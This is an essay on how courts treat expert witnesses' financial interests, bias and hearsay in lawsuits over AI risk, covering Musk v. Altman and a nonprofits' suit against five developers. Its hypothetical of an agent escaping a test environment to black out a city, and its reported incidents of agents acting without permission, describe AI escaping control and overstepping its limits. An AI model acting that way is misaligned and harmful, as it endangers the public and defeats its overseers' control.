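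Suppose an AI agent escapes from a frontier developer's test environment, breaks into an electric utility's computers and cuts off power to a city. The utility sues the developer in federal court for negligence, and a jury has to decide whether the developer should have expected such an attack and guarded against it. Both sides will want experts, and each side's lawyers will try to discredit the other's.

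### Disclosure before trial

Under Rule 26 of the *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure*, an expert hired to testify must sign a written report. It must give the expert's opinions and the reasons for them, the data considered, and the expert's publications from the previous ten years. It must also list every case in which the expert has testified in the previous four years and state what the expert is paid for the current one. The other side can question the expert under oath at a deposition. Most of the expert's messages to the hiring lawyers stay private, but messages about pay don't.

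These reports reveal fees much better than other interests. An expert could leave out a research grant from Coefficient Giving or shares in Anthropic, because neither is pay for testimony. The list of past cases may not help much either. Shook (2026), in *Suggested Amendment to Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 26(a)(2)(B)(v)*, pointed out to the federal rules committee that the rule doesn't specify what identifying information the list must contain. Without enough detail to find an old case, a lawyer can't check whether the expert said the opposite for another client.

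Employees may have to put even less in writing. According to the law firm Brooks Kushman (2026), only specially hired experts and employees who regularly give expert testimony as part of their jobs must write the full report. Other employees just have to state the subject of their testimony and summarize the facts and opinions they will give. The developer's head of safety might therefore own shares worth millions and still disclose less in writing than a professor who charges by the hour. The utility's lawyers would have to ask about the shares at the deposition.

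Professional rules generally forbid lawyers from paying an expert a fee that depends on winning, but they don't stop an expert from owning shares that will rise if one side wins.

### The motion to exclude

A lawyer can ask the judge to exclude an expert before the jury hears the testimony. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence (U.S. Code, *Rule 702. Testimony by Expert Witnesses*, 2023), the side offering the expert must show that "it is more likely than not" that the testimony meets four conditions. The expert's specialized knowledge must help the jury, the testimony must rest on enough facts or data, the methods must be reliable, and the opinion must reflect a reliable application of those methods to the case.

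In three decisions, the Supreme Court explained what judges should look for in expert testimony. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), it told judges to act as gatekeepers for scientific testimony. They can consider whether anyone has tested the expert's theory, whether it has been peer reviewed, how often the method gives wrong answers, and whether other scientists accept it.

*General Electric v. Joiner* (1997) concerned an electrician who blamed his lung cancer partly on chemicals at work. His experts relied on studies in which researchers had injected infant mice with massive doses. The Court held that a judge may exclude an opinion when the gap between the data and the conclusion is too great, and that appeals courts should normally defer to that decision. The Court extended the gatekeeping duty to experts who rely on experience rather than science in *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael*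 (1999), which involved an expert on tire failures.

Berger (2011) recounts in *The Admissibility of Expert Testimony* that lawyers soon began filing "Daubert motions" to keep out their opponents' experts. But according to Cruz (2023), courts admit expert testimony more often than they reject it, and judges tend to say that an attack on an expert's opinion concerns its weight rather than its admissibility. The 2023 amendment partly responded to that habit. Judicature's *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* explains that the amendment rejects earlier decisions that treated unreliable methods as a matter of weight. The amendment therefore makes it easier to exclude an expert for bad reasoning, but it doesn't make a financial stake grounds for exclusion.

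The main qualification to this rule comes from the next stage of the *Daubert* case, after the Supreme Court sent it back to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. Two children had been born with limb defects after their mothers took Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness. Every published study had found that the drug didn't cause birth defects. The children's experts disagreed, but none claimed to have studied Bendectin's effect on limbs before being hired to testify.

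Judge Kozinski (1995), in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc. (on Remand)*, wrote that being paid "does not necessarily cast doubt" on an expert's reliability, since few experts testify for free. But he thought it very significant whether an opinion came from independent research or was developed for the lawsuit. An expert with earlier findings is less likely to have reached them for the fee, and can't easily change them later to please a client. Lawyers also have fewer experts to choose from when only a few people were already studying the question.

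Under Kozinski's approach, experts who developed their opinions for the lawsuit can still testify, but they need other objective support. They can publish the work in a peer-reviewed journal, or explain their method step by step and cite an outside source, such as a textbook, showing that at least a recognized minority of scientists use it. The Bendectin experts had done neither, and the court excluded their testimony. Kozinski made an exception for fields like fingerprint analysis, where most of the work is done for the courtroom. In the blackout case, an investigator who reconstructed the agent's escape could ask for similar treatment, because nobody could have studied the escape before it happened.

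In a note reproduced in Crushendo's *Federal Rules of Evidence*, the committee that amended Rule 702 in 2000 put Kozinski's question first in a list of further factors for judges to consider. The list also includes whether the expert has been as careful as in ordinary professional work, and whether the expert's field is known to produce reliable answers, which could be a serious problem for testimony that forecasts extinction.

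Kozinski's question helps judges identify opinions bought for a trial, but it doesn't cover most of the interests in the AI dispute. If Anthropic tests its models in the ordinary course of business, the work is independent of a later lawsuit, even though Anthropic paid for it and has billions of dollars at stake. A professor with no shares who first studies the question for the utility does worse on this factor. The distinction makes some sense, because the company didn't know what the lawsuit would be about when it ran the tests. But the tobacco reviews that Barnes and Bero studied show that a sponsor can influence conclusions without any particular trial in mind.

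### Cross-examination and its limits

If the judge admits the expert, the other side's lawyer can raise the expert's interests before the jury. The leading case, *United States v. Abel* (1984), was about a bank robbery and had no expert witnesses. A man named Ehle testified that Abel had taken part. A defense witness, Mills, said Ehle had told him in prison that he planned to accuse Abel falsely. Prosecutors then brought Ehle back to say that all three men belonged to a secret prison gang whose members had sworn to lie for one another.

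The Supreme Court held that the jury could hear this. The treatise chapter *Bias Impeachment* quotes the Court as saying that proof of bias is "almost always relevant", because jurors need it to judge whether testimony is accurate. A lawyer doesn't have to accept a witness's denial and can prove bias with other witnesses and documents. The Court also let jurors hear what kind of gang it was, because belonging to a group whose members swear to lie for one another is a much stronger reason to doubt a witness than belonging to an ordinary club.

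The evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore distinguished three reasons to distrust a witness, in a passage the appeals court quoted in *United States v. Gambler*. He used "bias" for personal favor or hostility, "interest" for the influence of the witness's connection to the case, and "corruption" for conscious dishonesty. Ng's accusation of lying is about corruption in Wigmore's sense, while Serazio's milder version of the hype charge is about interest. In *Abel* the Supreme Court included self-interest under bias, so a lawyer can raise either bias or interest.

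In *United States v. Philip Morris*, the government's case against the tobacco companies, government lawyers addressed witnesses' financial interests. David Townsend, who had worked at R.J. Reynolds as a scientist for 27 years, testified for the defense. A government lawyer suggested that he might have earned promotions and generous bonuses by testifying in 22 tobacco lawsuits, according to California Healthline's *Defense Calls First Witness in DOJ Racketeering Case Against Tobacco Companies*. The government also tried to show that one of its own witnesses had nothing to gain. In *Written Direct Testimony* (Kessler, 2004), a former head of the Food and Drug Administration is asked early on whether anyone paid him to prepare, and he answers "No".

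Under Rule 403, a judge may exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfairly prejudicing the jury, confusing the issues or wasting time substantially outweighs its value. In *Abel*, the trial judge stopped the prosecutor from asking how the gang punished disloyal members. The rule also applies to expert testimony, and a Federal Judicial Center guide for judges includes prejudicial language and an "aura of scientific infallibility" among its examples. In front of a jury, a judge could reasonably forbid labels like "doomer", OpenAI's word for Stuart Russell.

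At the end of the trial, the judge usually tells jurors that they may consider each witness's interest in the outcome, but nobody tells them how much to discount the testimony because of it.

### Experts appointed by the court

Judges who distrust both sides' experts can appoint one of their own under Rule 706 (U.S. Code, *Opinions and Expert Testimony*, 2011). The judge can ask the parties for names but doesn't have to choose from them. Both sides may question the appointed expert and still call their own experts. In most civil cases, they share the cost of the appointed expert as the judge directs.

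Judges rarely appoint their own experts, though doing so seems an obvious answer to interested testimony. Joe Cecil and Thomas Willging surveyed federal trial judges for the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, and reported in *Court-Appointed Experts* (1993) that only about 20 percent had ever appointed an expert. About half of those had done it only once. Judges saw appointment as a measure for unusual cases and didn't want to interfere with the parties' control of their own evidence.

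In an AI case, the judge would also have trouble finding a neutral expert. Many of the people who know most about frontier models work for a developer, used to work for one, or depend on grants from people who invested in one. An academic without those ties might already have signed the 2023 extinction statement or written a book calling AI a con. The judge could appoint someone from a neighboring field, such as computer security. That expert would know less about AI but might know enough about computer break-ins to help in a case about a blackout.

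### What judges have written

The clearest example of judges rejecting research because of who paid for it is footnote 17 of *Exxon Shipping v. Baker* (2008). The Supreme Court was reviewing $2.5 billion in punitive damages for the Exxon Valdez oil spill, and one question was whether juries set such awards unpredictably. Researchers had tested this by giving the same imaginary case to many mock juries and comparing the results. Litigation and Trial's *SCOTUS Brings the Hammer Down on Sunstein for Selling Out* (2008) reproduces the Court's list of this work, a book and three articles by scholars including Cass Sunstein and the Nobel laureate Daniel Kahneman. Justice David Souter wrote in the footnote that because Exxon had helped fund the research, "we decline to rely on it."

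Souter didn't identify any mistake in the studies, so he discounted them only because of their funder's interest in the outcome. Many scholars thought this was wrong. The law firm Horvitz & Levy published a comment by a law professor who called the work "really top notch" and found the footnote troubling, partly because a court may sometimes have no other research on a question. Epstein and Clarke (2010), in *Academic Integrity and Legal Scholarship in the Wake of Exxon Shipping*, argued that courts should judge research by its reliability, validity and transparency instead of looking only at who funded it.

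Their advice is sound for judges with the time and training to follow it, but Souter had some reason for caution. The studies appeared between 1998 and 2002, while Exxon was still fighting a 1994 verdict, and no trial lawyer had cross-examined the researchers about them. The predictability of juries was also a legislative fact, which the justices could have taken straight from the journals.

The footnote may not have hurt Exxon, since the Court still found punitive awards too unpredictable and cut this one to about $500 million. ABA Journal's *Footnote 17 in Exxon Decision Gets Dissed and Dissected* reports that critics complained Souter had disclaimed the studies but adopted their approach. A court can more easily refuse tainted evidence when the result doesn't depend on it. The footnote also didn't require trial judges to exclude sponsored research.

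Judge Gladys Kessler, who decided the Philip Morris case in 2006 without a jury, was much less willing to dismiss experts for their connections. The tobacco companies had attacked the government's witnesses as longtime members of "the public health community". In a passage quoted by Mooney in *Seven Days to Go*, she called it "patently absurd" to think that people would testify unreliably because they had spent their careers trying to improve public health. She compared this to claiming that nobody should believe the companies' witnesses because most of them had earned enormous sums from large corporations, and she called both kinds of attack "foolish".

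Kessler's comparison applies well to AI, where "she belongs to the AI safety community" and "he is paid by the industry" are attacks of the same kind. But Kessler did consider money. She found that tobacco lawyers had picked out "friendly" scientists, paid them enormous fees and often hidden the connection. She treated the secret payments and the lawyers' control over research as evidence of the fraud itself. An appeals court upheld most of her decision in May 2009 (Harris, 2009, *DC Circuit affirms Phillip Morris case giving major victory for plaintiffs*).

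She was also openly skeptical of an executive. The Los Angeles Times' *Judge Calls Tobacco Exec’s Testimony ‘Self-Serving’* reported that during the trial, after reading hundreds of pages of testimony from the head of Philip Morris USA about how wonderful the company was, she asked a government lawyer, "don't you think I can take that into account?" She was discounting his testimony because of his interest, but he was the company's chief executive, not an outside expert. He was also praising his company, which one would expect him to do whether or not it deserved praise.

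In *Held v. Montana*, a judge rejected an expert's testimony because of its errors. Sixteen young people challenged a state law that kept officials from considering greenhouse gas emissions in environmental reviews. The economist Terry Anderson, a witness for the state, gave short answers to three questions about emissions. The Montana First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Order* (2023) describes his testimony as "not well-supported" and containing errors, and gives it no weight. It calls the plaintiffs' emissions expert, Peter Erickson, well qualified and credible.

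Anderson had spent years running a free-market environmental institute in Montana, which an opposing lawyer could have used to argue that he was biased. But the judge didn't mention his connections or his pay in the finding about his testimony, so *Held* isn't proof that judges discount interested experts. *Held* was also a state case, so the judge wasn't applying the federal rules.

Judges sometimes give an expert's views less weight because the expert has a stake in the outcome, but of these three decisions, only in *Exxon* did the court do this to researchers, and it had not heard them testify. Written opinions may understate how often this happens. A judge who distrusts an expert over money has good reason to look for mistakes and write about those instead, because an appeals court can check them much more easily than it can check a suspicion.

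### Surveys of judges and studies of jurors

Judges complain about partisan experts more than their reasons for excluding them would suggest. The Federal Judicial Center surveyed 335 federal judges in 1991 and 303 in 1998. *Judge and Attorney Experiences, Practices, and Concerns Regarding Expert Testimony in Federal Civil Trials* (Carol Krafka and colleagues, 2002) reports that the most frequent problem in both surveys was experts who abandoned objectivity and became advocates for the side that hired them.

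In 1991, 75 percent of judges surveyed said they had admitted all the expert testimony in their most recent civil trial with experts. By 1998, after *Daubert*, that had fallen to 59 percent. But when judges excluded testimony, their usual reasons were that it was irrelevant, that the witness wasn't qualified or that it wouldn't help the jury. They saw partisanship as the biggest problem with experts and mostly left it to cross-examination. These surveys are old, and the 2023 amendment may have changed how often judges exclude experts.

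Mock-jury studies suggest that cross-examining experts about their fees can make jurors trust them less. In *The "Hired Gun" Effect* (2000), Joel Cooper and Isaac Neuhaus varied how much an expert earned and how often the expert testified. When the expert was highly paid and testified often, readers tended to see a hired gun, whom they neither liked nor believed. The effect was stronger when the testimony was hard to follow.

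Real jurors seem to pay attention to both the expert and the evidence. Sanja Kutnjak Ivković and Valerie Hans interviewed 55 jurors from seven civil trials for *Jurors' Evaluations of Expert Testimony* (2003). The jurors considered experts' credentials and motives, but also whether the testimony was complete, consistent and clear. In the blackout case, testimony about how a neural network came to attack a power company would be harder to follow than most, so an expert's financial interests would probably matter more than usual. But Cooper and Neuhaus tested fees, and jurors might react differently to shares or a research grant.

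### Three witnesses in the blackout case

The developer calls its head of safety, who testifies that the company's precautions were as good as anyone's and that the agent escaped through a flaw nobody knew about. The utility's lawyer would ask how many shares she owns, how a large verdict would affect their value, and whether her bonus depends on releasing models on time. If she had publicly warned for years that agents might escape human control, the lawyer would also ask why she let this one run on a computer with a route to the internet.

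She could probably describe the tests she ran before the blackout and what she concluded from them. She did that work for her job, not for the lawsuit, which favors admitting it under Kozinski's question even though she owns shares. The judge would probably exclude her estimate of the chance of human extinction, which has no known error rate and doesn't help a jury decide who should pay for a blackout. She also couldn't tell the jury that the company had met its legal duty, because experts generally can't give legal conclusions.

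A safety chief's shares in her company could matter even before the trial. In *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing Products* (2000), the Supreme Court indicated that a judge deciding whether a case needs a jury should accept uncontradicted evidence from the side seeking to end the case, at least when it comes from disinterested witnesses. A developer would therefore have trouble getting the case dismissed on her word alone.

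The utility's expert is a researcher who depends on grants and has published experiments in which agents broke out of test environments. The developer's lawyer would ask about the fee listed in the expert's report and about the grants, which the report may not mention. The lawyer would also ask whether the funder holds shares in one of the developer's rivals, whether the next grant would be as likely if the experiments had found nothing, and whether the researcher has called for a halt to the kind of work the developer does.

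All of those questions are fair because they concern money or hostility to a party. The lawyer might also want to ask at length about effective altruism, its donors and the researcher's friends. After *Abel*, some of that is relevant, but only if the lawyer can connect it to a reason to slant this testimony. A judge would probably allow a few questions and stop the rest under Rule 403 to keep the trial from becoming about a social movement.

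The judge would probably admit the researcher's published experiments, especially if other laboratories have repeated them. A claim that the same weakness caused this blackout would need more support, such as an examination of the developer's logs. Without that support, the judge could find too wide a gap between the data and the conclusion, which is why the experts' testimony was excluded in *Joiner*.

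The developer's other expert is a skeptic whose startup has raised money on the theory that language models are a dead end. The skeptic testifies that no sensible engineer would have expected an agent to carry out such a long attack, because small errors add up until the plan fails. On cross-examination, the utility's lawyer would ask who invested in the startup and whether those investors also own shares in the developer or pay for campaigns against AI regulation. The lawyer would also bring up any of the skeptic's confident predictions that turned out wrong.

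The skeptic's method could be a bigger problem than the investors. If the skeptic relied on LeCun's formula for accumulating errors, the utility would show that current agents often correct their mistakes and would ask the judge to exclude the calculation. Publishing the argument years earlier would count in its favor under Kozinski's approach, but wouldn't make the formula fit current agents.

A judge would probably not let the skeptic tell the jury that companies warn of catastrophe as a form of marketing. Experts in computer science have no special knowledge of what executives privately believe, and courts often exclude expert opinions about a company's motives, as a federal judge did in 2004 in litigation over the diabetes drug Rezulin. A lawyer who wanted to persuade a jury that the warnings are hype would do better to call the executives as witnesses and show them their own emails.

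## AI lawsuits in which the charge has been raised

In April 2026, a lawyer for OpenAI in *Musk v. Altman* questioned Elon Musk under oath about his fear of AI and confronted him with his old emails. Musk had also hired a professor to testify that AI could cause a catastrophe, so the judge had to deal with warnings from both an interested executive and an expert witness.

Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and gave it about $38 million. He accused Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and the company of betraying a promise to keep it a charity, and Microsoft of helping them. His claim could have reached $134 billion, according to Local News Matters, and he wanted Altman off OpenAI's board. Altman replied that Musk was trying to hobble a competitor of xAI, which Musk had launched in 2023.

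Musk said he had insisted on a nonprofit because he feared what a profit-seeking company would do with AI. He could win without proving that AI was dangerous, but his lawyers wanted the jury to understand his fear. Their only expert on AI itself was Stuart Russell.

### Russell's four opinions

OpenAI asked Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers to exclude Russell. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a "doomer" in court*, its motion called him a "prominent AI doomer" who had "made a career giving public lectures warning that AI might kill off humanity". The motion also called his views "dystopian", "speculative" and "alarmist". Altman had signed the same 2023 statement on extinction as Russell. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that OpenAI had subpoenaed during the case, accused the company of a double standard.

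That criticism is fair about the motion's language but less fair about its purpose. Altman could consistently think that extinction deserves the world's attention and that it is irrelevant to a trial about a charity. But OpenAI's lawyers went beyond arguing relevance when they called Russell's views alarmist, even though their client's chief executive had endorsed the most alarming of them.

Gonzalez Rogers, of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, ruled on March 25 in *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026). She found Russell qualified because he had studied AI for nearly fifty years and published extensively on it, and then considered his four opinions one by one.

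| Russell's opinion | OpenAI's objection | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| AI is a powerful and transformative technology | Irrelevant and prejudicial | Admitted |
| Without more progress in understanding and controlling AI, it poses substantial risks of misuse, systemic effects and malfunction | Irrelevant and prejudicial | Admitted |
| Companies and governments have very strong incentives to pursue AGI despite the risks | Based only on Russell's say-so and an anonymous news article | Admitted |
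| If nobody adequately addresses the risks, they could become catastrophic | Speculative and unreliable | Excluded |

Russell hadn't examined OpenAI's safety practices. Gonzalez Rogers thought Russell's first two opinions could still help the jury decide whether OpenAI had broken its charitable commitments by pursuing profit, because the power and risks of AI were part of Musk's theory of the case.

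The judge admitted Russell's third opinion because of his long experience and because he had cited evidence of massive private investment. She counted his policy work on AI safety and his role in founding the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI as part of that experience, though David Sacks would probably call these activities signs of bias.

The ruling on the third opinion could also help skeptics. If an experienced researcher may tell a jury that companies have strong incentives to build AGI, another might ask to testify that companies have strong incentives to exaggerate its dangers. Both opinions would be about the industry's incentives in general, so neither would be testimony about what a particular executive believed, which courts often exclude.

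The fourth opinion failed because Russell cited other people's estimates of the probability that AGI would cause human extinction. OpenAI complained that these came from "unsourced hearsay that he hasn't analyzed himself". At a hearing on March 13, Musk's side confirmed that Russell didn't adopt the estimates as his own.

Experts may rely on information that a jury couldn't otherwise hear, if others in their field would reasonably do the same, but they have to use it to form their own opinion. Gonzalez Rogers quoted an appeals court's rule that an expert can't be "a conduit or transmitter for testimonial hearsay". If Russell simply repeated someone else's estimate, OpenAI's lawyers couldn't cross-examine that person about how they had arrived at it. Gonzalez Rogers also found under Rule 403 that the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighed the value of Russell's opinion to the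 extent that the opinion relied on unsupported probabilities.

Local News Matters gives a slightly different account of the hearing, in which OpenAI's lawyer said that Russell himself had determined there was a 1 to 3 percent risk of such an event each year for ten years. If the risk were the same every year, it would total about 10 to 26 percent over the decade. Musk's lawyers answered that Russell had cited industry leaders' estimates only to support his view that there was some risk. The judge's order matches their version, so the figure shouldn't be treated as Russell's own forecast.

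Because of their answer, Russell did not have to defend a calculation, but the figures became hearsay. Even if he had adopted the figures as his own, his opinion might still have failed, because he would have had to explain how he reached them.

The same order shows that he wouldn't have needed much precision. Musk's damages expert, Paul Wazzan, estimated that between 50 and 75 percent of OpenAI's value came from Musk's contributions. OpenAI objected that he had cherry-picked his factors. Gonzalez Rogers admitted the estimate because Wazzan had named four factors and explained how they led to his range, and she left the jury to consider OpenAI's objection when deciding how much weight to give it. An expert can give a jury a rough and disputable number if the expert worked it out and can defend it. Evan Hubinger published his figure of more than 10 percent for extinction without a calculation,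 so it would have trouble meeting even that standard.

Russell's motives were not the reason Gonzalez Rogers excluded the fourth opinion. She said nothing about his fee or the word "doomer", and she didn't find that warnings of catastrophe are exaggerated.

### Musk's own incentives

She was much more interested in Musk's motives. He asked her to keep out evidence about xAI, and she refused because "Musk's credibility and potential financial incentives are directly at issue." She let OpenAI ask how xAI was organized and how much the two companies competed, but she wouldn't allow a "mini-trial" about xAI.

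The difference comes mostly from what each witness testified about. Russell offered an opinion about technology, and the judge could examine its basis. Musk described promises and intentions from a decade earlier, and the jury had to decide whether to believe him. A witness's stake in the outcome is relevant to that decision, as the Supreme Court explained in *Abel*.

On the stand, Musk argued that nobody who hoped to profit from AI should control it, because otherwise it might end up "killing us all". He later acknowledged that xAI is a for-profit company. According to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, didn't attack Musk's concerns about the danger, but suggested that Musk was at least as interested in profiting from AGI as OpenAI's team was, and that his concerns grew whenever somebody else was in charge.

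Musk had testified that he met President Obama in 2015 to warn him about AI. Savitt asked whether anyone but Musk had ever said that the meeting was about AI safety. Lopatto and Robertson (2026), who covered the trial live for The Verge, reported that Savitt also asked whether Musk had ever posted about AI regulation, and brought up xAI's fight against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. When he asked whether the worry about profit applied to xAI too, Musk said it was an issue across the board.

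The emails were more damaging. In 2016 Musk wrote to colleagues at his company Neuralink that setting OpenAI up as a nonprofit "might, in hindsight, have been the wrong move". He told the jury he had only been speculating. The email is good evidence against his claim that safety required a nonprofit, but it doesn't suggest he had invented the danger. In it he worried that Google's DeepMind was moving too fast for OpenAI to catch up, and he had told the public much the same thing.

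Musk did better when Savitt asked why he had never formed a nonprofit to pursue AGI if having one mattered so much. He answered, "I did. I created OpenAI," according to Piedmont Exedra.

### What the jury heard

On April 30, before the jurors came in, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo tried again to include extinction in Russell's testimony. "Those are real risks", he said, according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026). "I believe you may believe that", Gonzalez Rogers replied. Molo answered that many experts around the world shared his opinion and that "we all could die because of AI."

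Gonzalez Rogers ruled out any testimony about catastrophe or extinction, settling a question her March order had left slightly open. Russell's fourth opinion didn't contain a number, so Molo might have hoped Russell could still give it without the borrowed probabilities. But Gonzalez Rogers now objected to the subject itself. "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", she told the lawyers, according to the Associated Press report *Worries About AI’s Risks to Humanity Loom Over the Trial*, published in SecurityWeek.

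The judge in the OpenAI trial also pointed out that Musk, "despite these risks", was creating a company in the same field. The A.V. Club's *OpenAI trial judge tells Elon Musk to knock it off* quotes her as saying that some people didn't want to put "the future of humanity in Mr. Musk's hands". Critics of Dario Amodei make the same argument when they say that his conduct doesn't match his warnings. The jury wasn't in the room when the judge made these remarks, and she told the lawyers that they weren't going to get into the subject.

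Russell testified on May 4, and Musk's side had 30 minutes to question him, according to *Individual vs. systemic risk* (2026), part of The Verge's live coverage. Russell spent the first 20 on a general survey that included biased algorithms, chatbots that reinforce delusions, and lost jobs. The judge sustained an objection when he got to jobs. He also mentioned Anthropic's Mythos, but OpenAI's lawyer had the remark struck from the record because it was outside the scope of his testimony. Russell did tell the jury that the first company to develop AGI would have "a very big advantage", and that the resulting race was itself a threat to humanity.

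Reports differ on his fee. The Associated Press put it at $5,000 an hour. The Verge's figures, reposted in AIChief's *We now have a very boring expert witness testifying to AI risks*, were $4,000 an hour for the first 40 hours and $1,500 an hour after that. At those rates, the first 40 hours would have cost Musk $160,000. Mock jurors in Cooper and Neuhaus's experiment held fees like these against an expert.

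OpenAI's lawyers established on cross-examination that Russell wasn't evaluating the company's structure or its specific safety policies, according to a TechCrunch article that AIChief reposted. This was probably a better approach than calling him a doomer. Jurors could think Russell honest and well informed and still find that he hadn't helped Musk, and nobody was likely to ask why Altman had signed the same statement.

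The jurors heard about extinction from Musk, a witness with a rival company and billions of dollars at stake, and not from the professor. When Musk explained why he had wanted to start OpenAI, he said that AI could cure diseases and make everyone wealthy, "but it could also kill everyone".

The difference follows from what each man's words would have proved. Musk was describing his reasons, which mattered to the case whether or not his fear was justified. Russell would have been asking the jury to accept that the danger was real, which it didn't have to decide.

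The nine jurors sided with OpenAI on May 18 after less than two hours, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). Musk said he would appeal. He complained that the judge had made it safe to rob a charity if the robbers could "keep the looting quiet" long enough, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. His complaint suggests that he lost at least partly because he sued too late, which was one of OpenAI's defenses. If so, the jurors may not have had to decide whether his fear of AI was sincere, and the verdict is no evidence either way.

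### Four nonprofits sue five developers

Gonzalez Rogers had said that a federal court might one day hold a trial on AI's harm to humanity. On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits sought a similar trial in a California state court. The Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns Musk's AI business. The nonprofits' lead lawyer is Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey.

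The nonprofits want a judge to stop the five developers from building or releasing more capable systems. EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) reports that the order would also bar AI systems from independently conducting or directing research into such systems.

The nonprofits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private groups sue over business practices that break other laws. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices they call unlawful:

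- letting AI systems improve themselves recursively
- developing AGI or superintelligence
- releasing advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
- releasing systems that hack other people's computers
- releasing systems that can escape their developers' control

They also argue that the developers are creating a public nuisance, which in law means an unreasonable interference with the rights of the general public.

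Much of the opening of Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes AI executives. The nonprofits quote Altman on the end of the world, Amodei's 25 percent chance that AI goes "really, really badly", and Musk's comparison of AI development to "summoning the demon". A few paragraphs earlier, they write, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong." They say that science and independent experts support the warnings, and cite incidents in which AI agents acted without permission, including the July attack on Hugging Face and a false report to the Philadelphia police.

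The nonprofits' argument is the reverse of the hype charge. Sacks thinks the warnings are a reason to distrust the companies, while the nonprofits take them as true and ask why the companies are still allowed to build the technology.

Some of the quotations are weaker evidence than they look. The complaint quotes Altman as saying in 2015 that AI "will probably most likely lead to the end of the world". The Decoder quotes him as saying it will "probably, most likely, sort of lead to the end of the world". The added "sort of" and his next remark, that there would be great companies in the meantime, make it sound more like a dark joke than a forecast. Amodei's 25 percent also came with a 75 percent chance that things go well, as the Associated Press noted in Broadband Breakfast's *Advocacy Groups Sue AI Giants to Freeze New Models* (2026).

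The nonprofits first have to show that they can sue. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reported lawyers' doubts about suits of this kind in September, before the nonprofits filed. A private plaintiff under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat from advanced AI. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, holding that such spending counts if it serves the group's existing mission and isn't part of the lawsuit. Federal courts have become stricter about such claims, which may be one reason the nonprofits chose a state court.

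By November 13 no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled, according to Bot Mutiny. Florida's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in June over the safety of ChatGPT, asked a judge in September to stop the company from developing new models without outside oversight. That related request was also pending. OpenAI told Reuters that it had paused training its most capable models after Florida's filing and wouldn't resume until it had more safeguards.

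### Executives' words as evidence

Courts normally exclude hearsay, an out-of-court statement offered as evidence that its content is true. Rule 801(d)(2) of the Federal Rules of Evidence makes an exception for an opposing party's statements. If Anthropic is a defendant, the plaintiffs can offer Anthropic's own words against it. The rule also covers statements that employees make about matters within their jobs while they still work for the company.

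The rule rests on the idea that a company can't reasonably complain about having no chance to cross-examine itself, not on the reliability of such statements. The statement needn't have been against the speaker's interests when they made it, so a warning that an executive gave to impress investors is as admissible as a reluctant confession.

This means that plaintiffs suing Anthropic could offer Amodei's 25 percent estimate directly, even though Russell's fourth opinion failed because it passed along similar numbers from industry leaders. The estimate would still be hearsay against another defendant, such as Google, because Amodei is a competitor's chief executive.

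The rule also treats current and former staff very differently. In *Musk v. Altman*, Gonzalez Rogers excluded as hearsay a former OpenAI executive's posts about why he had left the company. A federal judge would probably do the same with Jacob Coxon's posts about leaving Anthropic if someone offered them to prove that AI is dangerous. Hubinger's posts supporting Coxon would have a better chance of being admitted, because Hubinger still worked there. The rule therefore favors statements from the people with more money at stake and tends to exclude those from people who gave up their jobs to speak, unless they testify.

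The nonprofits' case is in state court, so California's Evidence Code applies. It has a similar exception for a party's own statements, but an employee's statement counts only if the company authorized that person to speak for it on the subject. A chief executive would normally qualify, but Hubinger might not. The table shows how a court would likely treat the main quotations in the complaint.

| Statement | Speaker's position at the time | Prospects as evidence of danger |
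|---|---|---|
| A catastrophe could be too large for the whole insurance industry to cover (2026) | Anthropic, in its amended prospectus | Very good against Anthropic |
| 25 percent chance that AI goes "really, really badly" (2025) | Amodei, running Anthropic | Good against Anthropic |
| AGI could cause harms that "permanently destroy humanity" (2025) | Google DeepMind, in a research paper | Fairly good against Google |
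| AI will probably lead to the end of the world (2015) | Altman, months before OpenAI's founding | Poor, since he couldn't have been speaking for OpenAI |
| "Summoning the demon" (2014) and "civilization destruction" (2023) | Musk, years before SpaceX acquired xAI | Doubtful, since he doesn't seem to have been speaking for SpaceX |

A court could still admit the older quotations for another purpose. If the nonprofits offered Altman's 2015 remark only to show that OpenAI's leader had long known about the danger, it wouldn't be hearsay, because its truth wouldn't matter.

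The plaintiffs have the least material on Meta. They quote Mark Zuckerberg as saying that superhuman AI raises "many important concerns", which almost any executive would say. A company that has mostly played down the danger is therefore harder to sue in this way than one that has warned about it. If suits like this succeed, lawyers will presumably tell executives to stop giving interviews about extinction. Warnings would then become rarer, but more believable because the speaker would be taking a greater legal risk.

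Admitting a statement into evidence doesn't prove that it is true. Anthropic could call witnesses to contradict or explain it, and a judge could give Amodei's 25 percent figure very little weight because no calculation supports it. But the judge would have less reason to worry about prejudice than Gonzalez Rogers had, because California courts decide Unfair Competition Law claims without a jury.

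### How the companies might answer

None of the five developers has had to explain its leaders' warnings to the San Francisco court, so their defense can only be inferred. A company could say that the warnings were exaggerated, or at least that nobody should take them literally. Lawyers use the word "puffery" for sales talk so vague or inflated that no reasonable person would rely on it. In 2000, a federal appeals court held that the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." couldn't by itself support a false advertising claim.

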